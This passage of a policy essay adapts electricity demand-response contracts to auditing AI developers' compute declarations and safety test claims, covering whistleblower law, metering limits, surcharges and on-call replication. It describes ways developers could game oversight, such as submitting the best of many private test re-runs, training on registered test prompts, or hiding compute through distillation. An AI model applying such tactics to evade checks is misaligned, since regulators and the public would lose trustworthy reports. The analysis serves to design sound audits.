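Paying informants a share of fines would achieve little under California's current law. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so an informant on the same terms would get at most $300,000. A senior AI researcher may earn more than that in a year and could lose the job and the value of any shares in the company. If Europe fined a developer €1.5 billion, even a 10% reward would be €150 million. A reward that large might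 tempt some employees to wait while the violation grew, or to accuse an honest company, so the regulator would have to check each tip against the records before acting.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each employee who uses it a monthly update on their response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal costs if they win.

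Critics think SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects and weakened other safeguards. It doesn't protect contractors, or an engineer who schedules work on the chips and notices that a month of training is missing from a report. General California labour law would protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation to a government agency, but leaving compute out of a report may not be a violation, because SB 53 doesn't clearly cover compute figures. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to journalists.

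AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protection, according to Bauer-Kahan's office. The EU already protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees, and its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. The EU rules suit compute figures better because the EU requires developers to report those figures, but the rules may not help an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

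## Which parts of the contract carry over to AI reports

A regulator of AI developers might want to copy three features of the electricity contract: customers pay for the amount they declare, they have to act when called, and the calls are rare. Nobody seems to have tested any of these on AI developers, so applying them to compute figures and safety results is an extrapolation. The AI calculations in this section are illustrations, not published findings.

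The two settings differ most in what someone can measure. In demand response, nobody can measure a customer's baseline, but metering actual use is cheap. Muthirayan and colleagues assume it costs about $2 per customer, based on typical monthly metering charges. There are also far fewer AI developers than electricity customers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) mentions twelve leading companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

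| | Electricity baseline | Training compute | Safety test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the report | What the customer would have used, which nobody can observe | A past total that left records | How a model did in the developer's own tests |
| Tempting lie | Too high | Too low | Too safe |
| Cost of measuring | Impossible for the baseline, about $2 a month for actual use | Specialists' time and access to secret records | Little computing, but a lot of judgement |
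| Number of reporters | Hundreds or thousands | A few companies, more near Europe's lower threshold | About a dozen large developers |
| Stakes | Cents per event for a household | Whether legal duties apply | A delayed launch for the developer, possibly many deaths for the public |
| When a lie pays | When the customer is called | When nobody checks | When nobody checks |

### Charging for the declared figure

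In the random-call contract, uncalled customers pay for at least the amount they declared, so overstating it costs them money. Developers want to understate their compute, and a fee on declared compute would reward them for it, because they would save the fee on every unit they left out. To discourage this, the regulator would have to add a surcharge on measured use above the declaration.

Norway's electricity regulator has proposed a tariff of this kind for households. Customers subscribe to a level of power and pay a much higher price for anything they use above it. *Grid Tariffs Based on Capacity Subscription* (Bjarghov, Farahmand and Doorman, 2021) simulated the tariff with six years of data from 84 customers. The price was 0.5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for use below the subscribed level and 10 cents for use above it. Each kilowatt of subscription cost €67.50 a year, so an extra kilowatt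 saved money if the customer would use it for more than about 710 hours a year.

For compute, suppose that declaring one unit costs t, and the developer pays a surcharge s for each undeclared unit that the regulator finds. Leaving out a unit saves t and costs s with probability ad. Honesty is at least as profitable when

s ≥ t / (ad)

At a 4% chance of discovery, the surcharge must be 25t, which is the unpaid fee plus a penalty of 24 times the gain. If a meter ran all the time and caught 87% of understatements, 1.15t would be enough. The 87% is only illustrative, because it comes from power-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector can't measure how much training took place.

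Cheap, constant metering could thus replace very large penalties, and it would also make honest mistakes affordable. Suppose a developer declares 100 units and uses 105. At a surcharge of 1.15t per unit, it owes 5.75t for the extra five units, compared with 5t if it had declared them. At 25t per unit, it owes 125t, more than the fee for the whole run. Mistakes also cost little under the Norwegian tariff, where customers who chose each year's subscription from the previous year's data paid only 1.2% to 2% more in total than they would have with perfect foresight.

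Bjarghov and colleagues also studied a version in which a device physically holds customers to their subscribed level, but only when the grid is short of capacity. Their simulated grid was short for 291 hours in six years, or 0.55% of the time, with 148 of those hours in 2015 and only 10 in 2016. If customers could pay to exceed their level, the price would have to be higher than under the permanent tariff because it would apply so rarely. In a quiet year, a customer's best subscription could be close to zero. The researchers warn that customers may gamble on subscribing to nothing if the limits apply too rarely, and they recommend applying them for some hours every year even without a severe shortage. A developer facing rare audits has a similar reason to gamble on a low declaration.

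Like a proportional fine, a surcharge per unit can't deter a developer slightly above a legal threshold from underreporting. If staying below 10^25 FLOP is worth $10 million to the developer, the regulator would also need a fixed charge for crossing the threshold without declaring it. That charge would have to be about $11.5 million if the chance of discovery is 87%, or $250 million if it is 4%.

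The closest existing fee may be in New York. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), large developers will fund the state's oversight office through pro rata assessments. If the state ever based each developer's share on declared compute, every developer would have a new reason to declare less, and the state would need a surcharge to counter that incentive.

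### Why a power meter can't calculate the surcharge

A household's electricity meter measures the kilowatt-hours the household is charged for. A compute surcharge would need a count of operations, and power readings are a poor substitute because the energy used per operation varies. On one type of AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, since calculations with more digits use more energy.

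Knowing the format helps, but even if the declared and hidden work both use the same common 16-bit format, the readings can't rule out hidden work equal to 66% of what the chips could do at full speed. If the hidden work may use a faster format, the amount that can't be ruled out rises to 116%. The verifier can lower that to about 34% by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use, but only if it knows the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran. Otherwise the amount stays at around 100%, and no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use.

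Charging for the declared figure therefore carries over only in reverse, and only once regulators have a meter they trust to count operations. Until then, they would have to find undeclared compute by occasionally auditing logs and bills, and the surcharge would have to be closer to 25t than to 1.15t.

### Repeating a published result on call

Electricity customers have to show that they can cut their use when asked. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to show that it can repeat its results. The regulator would pick a published claim at random and give the developer a fixed time, perhaps three days, to rerun the test while an auditor watched.

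The developer would have to keep everything the test needs. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want the AI research conference NeurIPS to require such material for papers that make major safety claims, list what each kind of claim needs and what is usually missing:

| Claim | Material needed to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
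| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers during training, test software, the original model | The scoring model and the test software |
| Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | Protocol, warning threshold and its rationale, scope of the tests | Protocol and rationale |
| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methods, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Clear methods and independent access |

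Saved records can't show that a model would give the same answers again. For that, the developer needs the model itself. The testing tool described in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) saves every transcript, score and setting, but these files only let people recalculate the published results. *SoK* (2025), which presents a framework for testing attacks on language models, notes that exact replay requires the same hardware and software versions, and treats results from models hosted by a provider as measurements tied to a date.

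A developer would therefore have to keep a frozen copy of each tested version, including its filters, after customers had moved on to a newer one. Storage would be a small part of the cost, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Maintaining the old software and retaining staff who know how to use it would probably cost more. Tests that involve searching the web also need a frozen copy of the web pages. For one evaluation, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents so that others could reproduce the result.

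New York came close to requiring this. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says that the original bill required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for others to replicate the testing procedure. The amending bill, posted on the New York State Senate website, repealed and replaced the article that contained this duty.

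### Repeating part of a training run

Calls could also cover training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested a system for this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers planted three faults in a fine-tuning run of 100 steps, and the verifier drew ten points at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the record showed no change to the model but the re-run produced one. The check took 145 seconds, about 40% as long as the training. That share would be much smaller for a long run.

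Storage limits how much a developer can keep. In SciCheck, the draw takes place after each complete pass through the training data, and the scientist then deletes every checkpoint that was not drawn. Developers of large language models often train on most of their data only once, so they would need more frequent draws, perhaps weekly. But an auditor who received a tip months later could no longer check the deleted checkpoints.

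Repeating a training step exactly on different hardware is normally impossible, because computers round off when they add numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The developers of Open-1B, a language model described in *OPEN-1B* (2026), fixed the order of every such operation across a cluster of machines. Anyone can now replay any training step on a single ordinary machine and get an identical result, so an auditor would need no tolerance band for rounding. But the developers planned for this from the start and released all their data, code and checkpoints. A commercial developer might agree to plan for replay but would almost certainly refuse to release those materials, so the replay would have to take place on the developer's premises.

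### Why a paper demonstration would not do

Ketchup Caddy passed MISO's mock tests with old records. An AI developer could do much the same if it were allowed to answer an audit with paperwork. It could run a test many times and submit the log of the best run.

Even a real re-run can fail as a check if the developer does it in private. Suppose the developer reported that 1% of answers were harmful, but the true rate is 3%. The developer would have about a 7% chance of passing one re-run of 500 prompts. If it had time for ten independent private attempts and submitted the best, that chance would be about 52%. The auditor should therefore watch the test and count only the first run.

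The rules also have to define success. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study in which AI models tried to reproduce results from 36 research papers, accepted a result only if it fell within a range fixed in advance, and counted a missing result as a failure. A separate auditor traced each number back to the program that produced it, looking for copied measurements and altered outputs. A call to a developer could follow the same rules, with a lost model or missed deadline counted as a failure.

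Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as detailed tests of how much a model can help with biological weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let approved reviewers examine it in confidence. If that is impossible, a paper could still mention the claim that the material supports, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A regulator could treat a result the same way if the developer can't repeat it on request.

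Of the three features, this one carries over best. It is still an audit, so the penalty must be large if calls are rare. But it moves much of the work to the developer, which matters if the regulator can't commit to an audit rate. In the inspection game, reducing the regulator's cost per audit from 2 to 0.5 would lower the rate of misreporting from 5% to 1.25%.

### Claims that pay only when called

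The third feature, the low chance of a call, does not carry over to ordinary AI reports. A developer that understates its compute avoids legal duties as soon as it files the report, and one that makes a test result look better than it was can launch its model, so neither has to wait for a call to benefit. If an aggregator cuts the chance of a call from 10% to 1%, the exaggeration in the worked example falls from 8.3% of the baseline to 0.8%. But if a regulator with a detection rate of 80% cuts its audit rate from 10% to 1%, the penalty it needs to deter misreporting rises from 11.5 to 124 times the gain.

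For rare calls to encourage honesty, a false claim must benefit the person making it only when they are called, and must leave them worse off when they are not. A lottery for free time on a public supercomputer meets only the first condition. Applicants who exaggerate their needs gain only if they win, but they face no penalty if they lose, so long odds don't make them honest.

A hypothetical scheme that meets both conditions would pay developers to cut back on training in an emergency. Suppose a government calls each developer with a probability of 10% and pays those it calls $6 for every chip-hour by which their use falls below their declared plan. Developers it doesn't call must buy all the chip-hours they declared, at $2 each. If a developer has no use for extra chip-hours, overstating its plan by one earns it 60 cents and costs it $1.80 on average. By the same formula as in the electricity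 contract, honest reporting is more profitable as long as the chance of a call is below 25%.

Even this scheme has a weakness. In a real emergency the government would probably want every developer to cut back, and developers who expected that would exaggerate as much as they could.

### Changing the conduct to fit the report

The scheme would also waste computing if developers could use the extra chip-hours. Developers that weren't called would already have paid for those hours and might as well train with them, just as electricity customers that aren't called use the power they overstated. The programme would then speed up training at most companies, even though it was meant to slow it.

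A developer can't change the compute it has already used, but it can change its plans to fit the forecast that the European Commission expects before the main training run. If it forecasts 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and stops training there, the forecast is correct and the regulator has no reason to object. But the developer might compensate for the shorter run with computing that doesn't count toward the figure, for example by training the model to imitate a bigger one. The figure would then be accurate but would be a weaker guide to what the model can do.

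A fee on declared compute could have the opposite effect. A developer that has paid for 100 units and needs only 95 can use the last five without paying the regulator more, so it has less reason to stop early.

For safety results, the equivalent is training a model on the prompts in its own test. A locked copy of the tested version prevents the developer from doing this between publication and the call, but not before publication. The model might then give harmful answers to 1% of the registered prompts and 3% of similar ones, and every repeat of the registered test would produce the same 1%. The training would be beneficial if it also made the model safer on prompts it had never seen, but the auditor would have to add new prompts to the call to find out whether it had.
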